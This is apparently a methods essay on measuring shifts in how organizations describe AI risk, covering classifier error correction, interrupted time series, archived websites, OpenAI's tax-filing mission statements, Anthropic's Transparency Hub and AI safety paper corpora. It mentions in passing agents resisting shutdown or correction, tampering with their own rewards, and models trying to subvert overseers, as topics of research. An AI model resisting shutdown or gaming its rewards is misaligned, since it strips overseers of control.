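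The LessWrong classifier had an accuracy of 85 percent and put the share of tangible posts at 28.5 percent before ChatGPT and 39.5 percent after. Accuracy doesn't determine sensitivity and specificity, but if both were 0.85 in both periods, the true shares would be (0.285 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 19.3 percent and (0.395 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 35 percent. The rise would be about 16 points instead of the observed 11, because constant error rates shrink differences.

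Specificity could fall to 0.75 in the second year, for example if abstract posts from 2023 mention ChatGPT in passing. The second share would then be 0.145 / 0.60 = 24.2 percent, and the rise would be only about 5 points. At a specificity of about 0.71, there would be no rise. A change in the error rate too small for most studies to detect could therefore account for most or all of the estimated rise.

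Instead of constant error rates, one could also reasonably assume that the label's meaning stays constant, so that a post labeled tangible has the same chance of really being tangible in both years. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) distinguishes these two assumptions. Based on the first year's figures, that chance is 57.5 percent for posts labeled tangible and 4 percent for the others. Applying these to the second year gives a true share of 25.2 percent, so the rise is 6 points instead of 16. The paper suggests asking how the texts came about. If writers first decide what to warn about and then choose their words, constant error rates are more plausible. That seems to describe framing better, provided that writers keep choosing similar words. The two estimates also get closer as the classifier improves.

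Even the figure of 0.85 is uncertain, because it comes from 40 posts. A standard 95 percent interval for a proportion p in a sample of n, called the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.85, n = 40 and z = 1.96, the interval is (0.898 ± 0.121) / 1.096, or roughly 71 to 93 percent. If both error rates were constant and equal, the true rise would be 13 points at an accuracy of 0.93 and 26 points at 0.715, the lowest accuracy that doesn't make the first year's share negative. Sensitivity is even harder to estimate precisely, because only the tangible posts in the sample count towards it. If there were 14 such posts and the classifier found 12, the interval would run from about 60 to 96 percent.

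Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected share that includes this uncertainty. Here θ is the corrected share, o the observed one, n the number of machine-labeled texts, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of hand-coded texts that do and don't belong to the category:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

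Suppose people hand-code 200 random posts from each year and find both rates to be 0.85. Even if the machine labels an unlimited number of posts, the rise of 16 points has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The 400 hand labels alone would give a margin of about 9 points. So this correction is most useful for testing how fragile a published result is. For a new study with hand-coded samples from each period, design-based supervised learning makes better use of the same labels.

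Estimating a classifier's error rates once and applying them to every period can distort the results more than leaving the counts uncorrected. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) found this when comparing party manifestos with news articles on 19 values, such as security and concern for others, and checking the results against expert labels. Correcting the counts with error rates pooled across the two genres inflated the differences up to 3.9-fold. The classifier made more false alarms in the genre where a value was common. For one value, it wrongly flagged 8.1 percent of the manifesto sentences that lacked it, compared with 2.8 percent of such news sentences. Error rates can differ between periods in the same way.

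Correcting each group with its own hand-coded documents worked much better in comparisons between nine languages. With about 58 documents per language, this correction found 86 percent of the clear differences, while counting uncorrected labels found 49 percent. The advantage was modest with about 22 documents per language, or some 600 sentences, and with only 6 documents the correction did worse than no correction.

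In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found that when a language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions, a correction that used the same error rates for both put the weaker model ahead with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each group, with an interval for the difference between groups. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the rates are equal, since a small sample will nearly always produce one.

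Researchers seldom correct their results for classifier errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies that used text classifiers. Of these, 85 percent reported a measure such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results. Classifier errors can produce a false effect, although many researchers believe they can only hide a real one and therefore trust significant results. In the paper's example, a classifier of toxic comments was 92 percent accurate, but its labels showed a small negative relationship between toxicity and the number of likes that human labels didn't show.

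### Words that change their meaning

Error rates change over time partly because language changes. In 2018, AI safety researchers mostly used "agent" to mean an idealized decision-maker or a program that learns to play a game. By 2026, the word usually meant a commercial product that carries out office work. A classifier trained on recent texts may mistake an old thought experiment about an agent resisting shutdown for a report about a product.

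*No Time Like the Present* (2022), on software that moderates online comments, found that F1 fell by up to 0.31 when a classifier trained on earlier comments was applied to later ones containing many new words about COVID-19. The loss was smaller when a classifier trained on later comments was applied to earlier ones, probably because later writers still use most of the old vocabulary. For a study of AI risk, this is a mild reason to include recent texts when building the classifier.

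Errors can also cluster around the events researchers want to study. The accuracy of programs that detect sentiment in social media posts dropped by up to 23.4 percent at the height of the pandemic and 15.6 percent in the week of the 2020 US election, according to *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025). ChatGPT's release brought a similar rush of new words into writing about AI.

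Some classifiers lose little accuracy under such changes. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), one simulated change in the language of the inputs left a model's accuracy on the cases it decided by itself practically unchanged. Another change of inputs lowered that accuracy by 6 points, and swapping the meaning of some labels lowered it by 9.5. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), which tracks the grammar of the verb "consider", reports only 14 errors in 1,454 examples but still sorts them by decade and type of text. Sorting errors this way takes almost no extra work once the hand labels exist.

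Human coders also drift. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, had experts judge whether pairs of Chinese government directives belonged to the same policy area. After the team tightened the codebook, two coders agreed with each other on 88 percent of pairs but with the earlier labels on only about 43 to 45 percent. A team that coded old documents under the first version and new ones under the second would have found a large change that never happened. Coders should therefore code documents from all periods in random order, using one codebook.

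In the codebook field for the date of the AI system, "existing or expected soon" depends on when the author was writing. A warning about machines that write convincing fake news articles concerned the future in 2015 and the present in 2023. Coders need the publication date for this field, and perhaps a short list of what AI could do in each year. They can fill in severity and stance first, without seeing the date, so their expectations about the trend don't influence those answers.

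An apparent change in language sometimes comes from a change in how the texts were collected. In *Long-term word frequency dynamics derived from Twitter are corrupted*, Dodds, Minot and colleagues (2020) found faulty trends for about 10 percent of some 10,000 common words, caused by Twitter changing how it identified the language of tweets. Gaps in web archives can also create false trends.

### Many documents by the same author

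Most significance tests assume that each document is a separate piece of evidence. Documents from one organization resemble each other, because the same few people write them and copy from earlier ones. If each organization contributes m documents, and ρ measures their similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the effective sample size is:

effective size = number of documents / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

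With 20 organizations, 20 documents each and a ρ of 0.3, a year's 400 documents carry about as much information as 60 independent ones. If the catastrophic share rises from 30 to 40 percent between two such years, treating the documents as independent gives a standard error of 3.4 points for the change, which makes the rise look unlikely to be chance. With 60 effective documents a year, the standard error is 8.7 points, and the rise could easily be chance.

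This calculation somewhat overstates the error if the same organizations appear in both years, because their lasting differences then cancel out. A cluster bootstrap handles both situations. The researcher draws organizations at random with replacement, keeps all the documents of each one drawn, recalculates the change, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method for 65,704 pairs of review comments from only 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the program drew papers instead of pairs and also varied the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, so the interval covers both kinds of uncertainty. The method becomes unreliable with very few clusters, as in a study of five AI companies.

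### Before and after an event

Researchers often compare the average share before and after an event such as ChatGPT's release. This is misleading if the share was already changing. Suppose the share rises by half a percentage point every month for two years, and an event in the middle has no effect. The second year's average will still be 6 points higher than the first's.

An interrupted time series avoids that mistake by estimating the earlier trend and asking whether the later values depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the method with Italy's ban on smoking in public places. Using 59 months of hospital records, they estimated that admissions for acute heart problems fell by 11 percent after the ban. In a slightly adapted form, their equation is:

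Yₜ = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃(T − T₀)X

Y is the share in a given month, T is the number of months since the study began, and T₀ is the month of the event. X is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the trend before the event, β₂ is the jump at the event, and β₃ is the change in slope. In the example with no effect, β₂ and β₃ are both zero. Lopez Bernal and colleagues use T instead of T − T₀ in the last term, but then β₂ equals the jump only if the slope doesn't change.

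They advise deciding in advance whether to expect a jump, a new slope or both, and after what delay. Someone who tries every delay will probably find one that seems to show an effect. Choosing a delay is difficult for organizations' documents, since a blog post may appear within days of an event and a mission statement may change a year later. Neighboring months also tend to resemble each other, and if the model doesn't allow for this, its intervals will be too narrow. Small organizations may publish so little that a monthly share is mostly noise.

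The method can't separate the effects of events that happen close together. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had paid for AI safety grants, went bankrupt in November 2022, and ChatGPT came out at the end of that month. GPT-4 and the letter calling for a pause followed in March 2023, and the statement on extinction in May. A jump in the spring of 2023 could come from any of these. *Changes in Acute Myocardial Infarction, Stroke, and Heart Failure Hospitalizations*, a study of Tuscany in 2020, couldn't separate the effects of lockdown measures from those of fear of infection, so it treated them as one combined interruption. This is less informative but more honest than attributing the change to one of them.

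The choice of start date can even reverse a trend. Take these invented shares of catastrophic framing:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 20% | 22% | 35% | 28% | 26% |

The estimated change depends on the starting year. In 2025, the share was 4 points lower than in 2019, 6 points higher than in 2021 and 9 points lower than in 2023. Publishing the whole series lets readers compare starting years. A researcher can also rerun the analysis with false event dates. If the share jumps as much in a random month of 2021 as it did at ChatGPT's release, the jump at the release is weak evidence that the release had an effect.

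### What a comparison group adds

A comparison group is a set of similar organizations that went through the same period but weren't affected by the event. Suppose a funder starts asking its grantees to write about present harms. Near-term framing rises from 25 to 37 percent among them and from 15 to 23 percent among similar organizations with other funders. The general trend probably accounts for 8 of the 12 percentage points, which leaves 4 to attribute to the funder. Without the comparison group, the researcher would have attributed all 12 to the funder. A time-series analysis without a comparison group can overestimate effects in this way, according to *A comparison of four quasi-experimental methods*, a study of a reform of Irish hospital funding.

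The comparison also removes some of the classifier's drift if new vocabulary causes similar errors in both groups. This helps considerably when hand-coding is expensive, but it doesn't replace checking the error rates.

The subtraction assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. In *Are We in Control?*, Manca, Mackay and Lewsey (2026) simulated data with a known effect, including cases where this assumption was false. The most reliable approach overall was to subtract one series from the other and analyze the difference as a single interrupted time series, with a flexible curve for its underlying trend. They also found that tests on data from before the event often failed to detect that the groups' trends differed. Researchers should therefore test the comparison group and also explain why they expect it to have changed by the same amount without the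 event.

There is hardly any good comparison group for the release of ChatGPT, because everyone who writes about AI noticed it. Good comparison groups are easier to find for narrower events, such as a change at one funder or in one country. Lopez Bernal and colleagues also recommend looking for changes that reach different places at different times, because a general trend is unlikely to follow the same timetable.

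### A minimum standard for reporting

A study that reports a change in how organizations describe AI risk should publish at least the following:

- The trend for a fixed panel of named organizations, with each one's own figures and the number of its documents. Results that include newcomers belong next to it.
- The classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each period, with intervals and the number of hand-coded texts, and the trend both before and after correction. Intervals for the trend should treat organizations, not documents, as the independent units.
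- The trend under several reasonable codebooks. One might count warnings about bioweapons as catastrophic and another only warnings about extinction or loss of control. If the trend changes direction, that is the main finding.
- The texts, labels, prompts and code. If copyright prevents republishing the texts, their addresses and dates, together with the label for each passage, still let others repeat much of the work.

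The last point is feasible, since Chang and colleagues publish their labels, prompts, model outputs and scoring scripts. Free software exists for the corrections, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* lists packages for R and Python. Hand-coding takes the most work. At a minute per paragraph, one person needs 20 hours to code 200 paragraphs from each of six years, and a second coder needs another 20.

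## Websites, mission statements and archived pages

Measuring change requires dated texts, and an organization's website often doesn't provide them. When staff rewrite a mission page, the new wording replaces the old at the same address. Researchers can usually recover earlier versions from the Wayback Machine, a free service run by the nonprofit Internet Archive. It holds dated copies of web pages going back to 1996.

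### Rebuilding a site's history

The researcher first lists every page an organization's website has ever had. The current menu leaves out deleted pages, so it's better to start from the Wayback Machine's index, which gives the address and date of every snapshot it holds of the site. Links in old snapshots lead to more pages. The researcher then picks fixed dates, such as 1 March of each year, and downloads the snapshot of each page closest to each date.

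A program then removes menus, footers and cookie notices, because the same ones appear on nearly every page. If a nonprofit with a 200-page website adds "Existential risk" to its menu, that one edit will add 200 to any count of the phrase that includes menus.

The next step is to compare two versions of a page with a diff tool. The tool typically finds the longest series of lines that occur in both versions in the same order, and marks everything else as deleted or added. Web pages often store a paragraph as one long line, so changing a comma makes the whole paragraph look new. Comparing word by word avoids this. If "AI could cause human extinction" becomes "AI could cause serious harm", the tool marks only "human extinction" as deleted and "serious harm" as added.

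A website redesign can look like a change of message. Suppose a site has 400 sentences in 2022. After a redesign, 250 are still at their old addresses, 100 have moved to other pages, 20 have been reworded and 30 are gone. Comparing the old and new text at each address would flag 150 sentences, though the staff reworded or removed only 50. A researcher can tell moved sentences from changed ones by searching the whole new site for each old sentence. Moves are still worth recording separately, since a warning that goes from the front page to an old report will reach fewer people.

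### What the archive misses

The Wayback Machine saves pages at irregular intervals. If a snapshot from September 2022 has the old wording and the next one, from February 2023, has the new, nobody can tell from the archive whether the organization made the change before or after ChatGPT's release. Reports of such a change should therefore give both dates.

Archives can easily miss short-lived changes. If an archive takes a snapshot every g days and a change lasts d days, the chance of recording the change is about d/g when d is less than g, and certain otherwise. With a snapshot every 90 days, a warning that stays up for 30 days has a one in three chance of being archived. Well-known sites tend to get more snapshots, so OpenAI may seem to revise its pages more often than a small nonprofit only because the archive records more of its revisions.

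The Internet Archive never saved some pages, and site owners can ask it to exclude theirs. Text that loads only when a visitor clicks on a heading may also be missing from a saved copy, so a heading with no text under it isn't evidence of a deletion.

Collecting only the pages that are still online avoids the archive's gaps but introduces a worse bias. Suppose a nonprofit had 100 pages in 2020, 40 of which contained warnings of catastrophe, and later deleted 30 of those 40 and no others. A researcher who collects the surviving 2020 pages in 2026 will find 70, of which 10, or 14 percent, contain a warning. If 14 percent of the nonprofit's new pages also contain one, its language will seem unchanged, although the share has fallen from 40 percent to 14. Staff can also edit an old post without changing its date, so a surviving page from 2020 may contain wording from 2025.

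### Climate terms on US federal websites

The best precedent is a study of climate language by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a group that began monitoring US government websites around the start of Donald Trump's first term. *Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020* (Nost, Gehrke and colleagues, 2021) started from pages that experts and the public had suggested. A program followed the links on those pages until the list had 40,378 addresses.

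They kept addresses with a snapshot in the first half of both 2016 and 2020, and dropped news pages and very long addresses. This left 8,813 pages to compare, 22 percent of the list. They chose the first half of 2016 because some staff changed their language as soon as Trump won that November. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) renamed its Climate Ready Water Utilities program "Creating Resilient Water Utilities". However, early 2016 has far fewer snapshots, because a large effort to archive federal sites began only after the election.

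The team removed menus and footers, then counted 13 terms on each page. Use of "climate change" fell by an estimated 38 percent. The count stayed the same on 834 pages, but the term disappeared from many others, often because the EPA had removed the page. The agency blocked its whole climate change section in April 2017.

The 38 percent therefore combines deleted pages with rewritten ones. A second comparison gives some idea of the balance between the two. Nost and colleagues looked at the 186 pages that had used both "climate change" and "resilience", a vaguer word they suspected of replacing it. "Climate change" became rarer and "resilience" more common on 40 of these pages (21.5 percent). Both became rarer on 89 pages, in many cases because the page was gone, so in this small group, at least, cutting both terms was more common than swapping one for the other.

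Some changes in the counts meant little. Many uses of "hydraulic fracturing" disappeared from the EPA's pages because someone shortened link titles such as "Hydraulic Fracturing Study Fact Sheets" to "Fact Sheets". "Climate change" appeared more often under Trump in the Federal Register, where agencies publish proposed rules, because officials had to cite the climate rules they wanted to repeal.

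Redesign also affected a separate analysis of links between 2,478 EPA pages. The agency removed 22,023 links, about a quarter of the original number, and added 26,368. Many of the new links led to two pages, on open government and privacy, because the EPA had put links to them in every page's footer. The net increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the site became easier to navigate, and a fifth of the pages no longer had any links from the others.

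Nost and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. It includes only addresses that already existed in 2016, so it underestimates terms that were common on new pages, such as "energy independence". Their choice of terms is also a problem, because they picked the words that had changed most often in their own earlier reports. The study is good evidence that "climate change" became much rarer on these pages, but it can't show whether climate language changed more than language on other subjects. Counting a few unrelated terms, such as "drinking water", would have helped, as would a comparison with an earlier change of president, since every new administration rewrites some pages.

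Individual agencies also differed from the average. Overall, use of "climate change" declined more on pages deep within sites than on prominent ones, in large part because the EPA deleted entire sections. At the Departments of Agriculture and Energy and at the Forest Service, the term declined more on prominent pages. A study of AI safety organizations should likewise report front pages separately from the rest of the site.

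Two dates are too few to show when a change happened or whether it lasted. In an earlier count, Nost and Gehrke found that "climate change", "clean energy" and "adaptation" together fell by 26 percent between 2016 and 2018. That suggests much of the change came early, though the two counts cover different terms, so they can't form a single trend. The EPA relaunched its climate site in March 2021, according to EDGI's *Work in Progress* (2022). Someone who compared only 2016 with late 2021 could have missed four years without the site.

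A deletion alone also doesn't show why a page was removed. In 2017 the National Park Service took down the climate plans of 92 parks, which alarmed scientists, and later restored them after making the files accessible to disabled readers. Nost and colleagues also cite a 2018 survey in which 31 percent of respondents at the EPA and 26 percent at the Department of the Interior agreed that they avoided working on climate change or using the term. Staff may have done some of the rewriting to protect their programs, without orders from their superiors.

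### OpenAI's mission statement in its tax filings

Tax forms avoid many of the problems with snapshots. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to file one every year, and the form asks for a brief description of the organization's mission. The tax authority can use the answer to judge whether the nonprofit should keep its tax exemption, so the answer has more legal weight than a slogan on a website. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) extracted the answers for 2016 to 2024 and loaded them into Git, a program for tracking changes to software, to show each edit between versions.

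| Tax year | Safety wording | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "help the world build safe AI technology" | |
| 2018–2019 | Same | Drops the wish to share plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Same | "Benefit humanity as a whole" becomes "benefit humanity" |
| 2021 | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | The mission is now to build general-purpose AI |
| 2022–2023 | Same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Almost none |
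| 2024 | None | Drops "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and the goal of spreading benefits widely |

*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026), published in *Fortune*, reported that "safely" had been in every filing before the last one. The article's list of the statements shows that the word first appeared in the form for 2022 and lasted for two filings. The list also contains six versions, so the statement changed five times, not six. The mistake about "safely" makes it look as if OpenAI dropped a word from its original mission statement, when it had added that word fairly recently. Gioino's broader point still holds, because "safe AI technology" was in all eight earlier forms and is missing from the ninth.

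The apparent trend depends on which years one compares, and the year on a form can mislead because it is the year the form covers, not the year it was signed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 on 13 November 2024. If the form for 2022 followed a similar timetable, OpenAI added "safely" about a year after ChatGPT's release, though the label "2022" suggests that it added the word before the release. The form for 2024 became public in November 2025, a month after OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to become a more conventional for-profit business.

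That timing fits the interpretation of Ebrahim, the scholar who drew attention to the deletion. In *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, he argues that the new wording signals that the company puts profits ahead of safety. He also thinks it will be harder to hold the boards of the company and its foundation accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. The second argument is stronger because it depends on the document's content rather than the motives behind it.

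Several facts count against reading too much into the missing word. OpenAI cut the statement from 63 words to 13, removing nearly everything specific, not just the reference to safety. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, had already defined the mission in almost the same words as the short version, and for years the website and the tax forms gave different versions. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". OpenAI's website still described the mission as requiring progress on "AI's capability, safety, and positive impact in the world".

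Outside the mission field, OpenAI's 2023 form also mentions safety research and tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in its description of achievements. To show that safety language vanished from the 2024 form as a whole, one would have to compare that description too. Ebrahim himself notes that under the restructuring agreement, a safety committee could stop the release of a product, a power that probably matters more than an adverb in a mission statement.

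The series provides almost no information about framing. None of the six versions names a harm, so a coder would enter "not stated" for severity and cause each time.

### The White House commitments on Anthropic's website

In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies agreed to voluntary commitments proposed by the Biden administration, such as testing systems before release and researching bias. In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed that Anthropic had deleted these commitments from its Transparency Hub, a set of pages on how the company meets its promises. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), separate commitments on sexual abuse images stayed up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the deletion wasn't "a change in substance", that the company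 still followed the commitments and that it was working on a fix.

Later versions of the hub support his account of the fix. The White House commitments are fourth in a list of eight in the version Anthropic (2025) updated on 28 August. Deleting a web page wouldn't have ended the commitments, because under the September 2023 text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended them to last until regulation covered much the same ground. Trump had recently revoked Biden's order on AI, so it was reasonable to suspect a political motive, but the restoration makes a clumsy edit at least as likely. A researcher who compared only the start and end of 2025 might have missed the removal and restoration.

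The date printed on a page needs checking. The commitments also appear in another copy, which Anthropic (2024) marked as last updated on 19 November 2024, but the text mentions the Anthropic Economic Index, which the company launched in February 2025. Someone evidently edited the page without changing the date, so the copy can't prove that the commitments were online in November. The date of a snapshot would be more reliable, since the archive records it automatically.

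The three available versions of the hub also allow a small comparison of framing. The third is from 23 July 2026. These are the passages on identifying risks:

| | Marked November 2024 | August 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered by Anthropic's main safety policy | "risks" | "catastrophic risks" | "catastrophic risks" |
| Capabilities that require stronger safeguards | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research | Same | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
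| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Listed |
| Discrimination | Listed | Listed | Listed |

Catastrophic framing became more explicit, while near-term framing did not change. Some of the new language may come from legal requirements. Anthropic (2026) attributes the item on loss of control to its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53 and other rules.

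An organization that talks more about catastrophe isn't necessarily making stronger promises. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy in the first row of the table. The hub describes the update as reflecting the company's "current understanding of AI and mitigating catastrophic risk". Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the revision dropped the company's central promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds.

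Gallagher's examples come from Watchtower, a dashboard on which the Midas Project tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. It is useful for finding cases, but the group looks for broken or weakened promises, so a count of its entries can't show how often companies strengthen their policies.

Open Terms Archive collects documents without first judging whether they are newsworthy. Since 11 November 2025 it has checked 56 policy documents from 12 generative AI services twice a day, using the English versions that apply in the European Union. It should catch almost any edit that lasts half a day. The collection started too late to capture the Anthropic episode, and it covers the rules for using AI products, not mission statements or front pages. To track those pages, a researcher would have to set up similar monitoring now, because missed snapshots can't be taken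 later.

### Front pages of nonprofits

The same methods work on a small scale for the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A researcher could take the snapshots of their front and mission pages closest to 1 November in 2016, 2020, 2023 and 2026, remove the menus, and have two people fill in the codebook fields for each paragraph without seeing the dates. The text is short enough to read in full and publish next to the labels.

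The Center for AI Safety was founded in 2022, so it has no page for the first two dates and belongs in a separate column. The Future of Life Institute also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology, so a warning about extreme risks on its front page may not be about AI. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and its earlier pages are under that name and a different web address.

MIRI also announced in early 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. A front page for politicians and journalists will probably describe the danger more bluntly than one for mathematicians, even if the staff's beliefs haven't changed. Front pages are also short and often promote a current campaign, so one banner about a new book or petition could determine the label for a whole year. A second snapshot three months later would show whether the wording lasted. Even then,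 three nonprofits chosen for their prominence would illustrate how such pages can change but would be a poor basis for estimating a trend in the field.

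## Research papers

Research papers have a narrower audience than front pages, and authors write them mainly for the reviewers who decide whether a conference accepts them. An author who expects reviewers to dismiss extinction as speculation may leave it out. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that authors stress benefits over harms partly because they anticipate peer review.

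Many technical papers don't mention risk. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a hand-coded set of 100 machine-learning papers, of which 98 didn't mention possible negative impacts and 71 didn't mention any need in society. The lack of any mention of risk in a paper is therefore weak evidence of what its authors or their employer believe.

### Abstracts, introductions and checklists

Authors who mention a risk often do so in the introduction, to explain why their problem matters, and then spend the rest of the paper on methods and results. For example, a 60-paragraph paper might open with one paragraph on AI escaping human control and then describe a way to inspect a small model. A researcher who codes the whole text would find that less than 2 percent of the paragraphs discuss catastrophic risk. If the introduction has five paragraphs, a researcher who codes only that section would find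 20 percent. The abstract may not mention catastrophic risk at all.

It's best to code abstracts and introductions separately and report both. Abstracts for most papers are available in databases, which makes it easy to build a long time series. Introductions require the full text but contain more about motives. An organization that moves a warning from its introductions to its abstracts has made it more prominent, and a combined count could miss that change.

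Markus and colleagues used a similar approach on 101,919 AI papers from 2014 to 2024. They used a classifier to detect ethical or social concerns in the sentences of each abstract, introduction and conclusion. They also had a language model extract each paper's main research question from its title and abstract, and found that 12 percent of these questions concerned society. The second measure separates papers about a social problem from papers that mention one in passing. However, they pooled the three parts of each paper, and their category includes healthcare and hate speech, so the results don't measure the framing of AI risk.

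Conference checklists can also distort a word count. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors whether they discuss negative impacts, and its guidelines, which are printed in the paper, give disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) answers "We don't see negative societal impact in this work", but it still contains all those words because of the guidelines. Answers can be equally uninformative at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) criticizes superficial answers such as "Our work contains no risks". Researchers should delete checklists before counting words, or near-term framing will seem to jump in the year a conference introduces one.

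### "Mind the Gap!"

The largest study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics measures who writes papers with whom. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published since 2020 in twelve venues: four general AI conferences, five venues for language processing and three meetings on ethics, fairness or security. They searched these papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a test, the safety list wrongly flagged 41 percent of the papers that weren't about safety, and the ethics list wrongly flagged 56 percent of those that weren't about ethics. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen the titles and abstracts of the roughly 11,800 matching papers, which left 6,442.

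A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. The result was 2,874 pure safety papers (44.6 percent), 2,959 pure ethics papers (45.9 percent) and 609 mixed ones (9.5 percent). Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. These are the yearly totals that Roytburg and Miller give for both fields together:

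| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 510 | 667 | 938 | 1,181 | 1,871 | 1,275 |
| Change | | +31% | +41% | +26% | +58% | −32% |

The fall in 2025 is at least largely an artifact of missing data. The proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences, were not yet available. These conferences supplied 28 percent of the papers in the previous five years, and at that rate the 2025 total would have been about 1,770. Papers from EMNLP are probably missing too, because the data date from October and the conference met in November.

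The earlier growth is partly because the conferences grew. A 2026 LessWrong post, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, counts 3,669 accepted papers at the three biggest machine-learning conferences in 2020 and 8,905 in 2024, a 2.4-fold increase. Roytburg and Miller's total for safety and ethics papers grew 3.7-fold over the same years. If their other venues grew at a similar pace, the combined share of safety and ethics papers rose only about 1.5-fold.

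Keywords determine which camp a paper belongs to, so the measured distance between the two camps depends on the choice of keywords. The appendix lists 81 safety terms, fewer than the 114 given in the text, and only nine of them fall under catastrophic and existential outcomes. Others include "testing", "validation" and "jailbreaking", so a paper can count as a pure safety paper without mentioning catastrophe. The near-equal size of the camps also depends on the choice of venues, since two conferences on ethics and fairness supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers.

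A deeper problem with the 83.1 percent is that Roytburg and Miller label authors by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a paper together automatically share some keywords. Suppose each paper were labeled by a coin toss and each author took the majority label of their papers. If two co-authors had three papers each, one of them shared, each would match the shared paper's label with probability 3/4. They would match each other with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5 percent, even though the labels mean nothing. The study's significance test shuffles labels among authors, which removes this built-in agreement from the comparison and makes the real network look more divided. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

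The figure can't be calculated from the published definitions either. Someone with only pure safety papers can't have written a paper with someone who has only pure ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. The reported rates (83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers) are consistent with each other only if the calculation had no mixed category, but 51 percent of the authors in the network are mixed. The calculation most likely assigned each of them to the nearer camp. If so, the figure describes people who lean the same way, many of whom have used both vocabularies.

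A less dramatic but more persuasive result from the study is that 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. But only 15 percent of ethics–ethics pairs were connected, so ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another. There is probably a divide, but it's smaller than the 83.1 percent figure suggests.

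Roytburg and Miller also mistakenly report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between two people who reviewed 120 of the language model's decisions. That figure is the raw agreement (111/120). If about half of the sample passed the filter, kappa would be near 0.85, which is still very good.

Excluding preprints, which are papers posted online without waiting for peer review, matters more for a study of organizations. Roytburg and Miller excluded them to avoid counting papers twice and because they had not been reviewed. However, many safety organizations publish mainly preprints, reports and blog posts. The LessWrong post found 2,328 safety papers at the three big conferences from 2019 to 2026, but only nine were on AI control, which aims to keep models safe even if they try to subvert their overseers. A corpus of conference papers would therefore contain almost nothing on that subject.

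### How search terms change the field

*AI Safety for Everyone*, a review by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, seems to contradict the picture of two camps. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed work for AI terms combined with variants of "safe", "robust" and "align", then followed references to and from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as classifiers that fail when some training labels are wrong. The few papers on existential risk were in the smallest group, "undesirable behavior", together with work on agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards.

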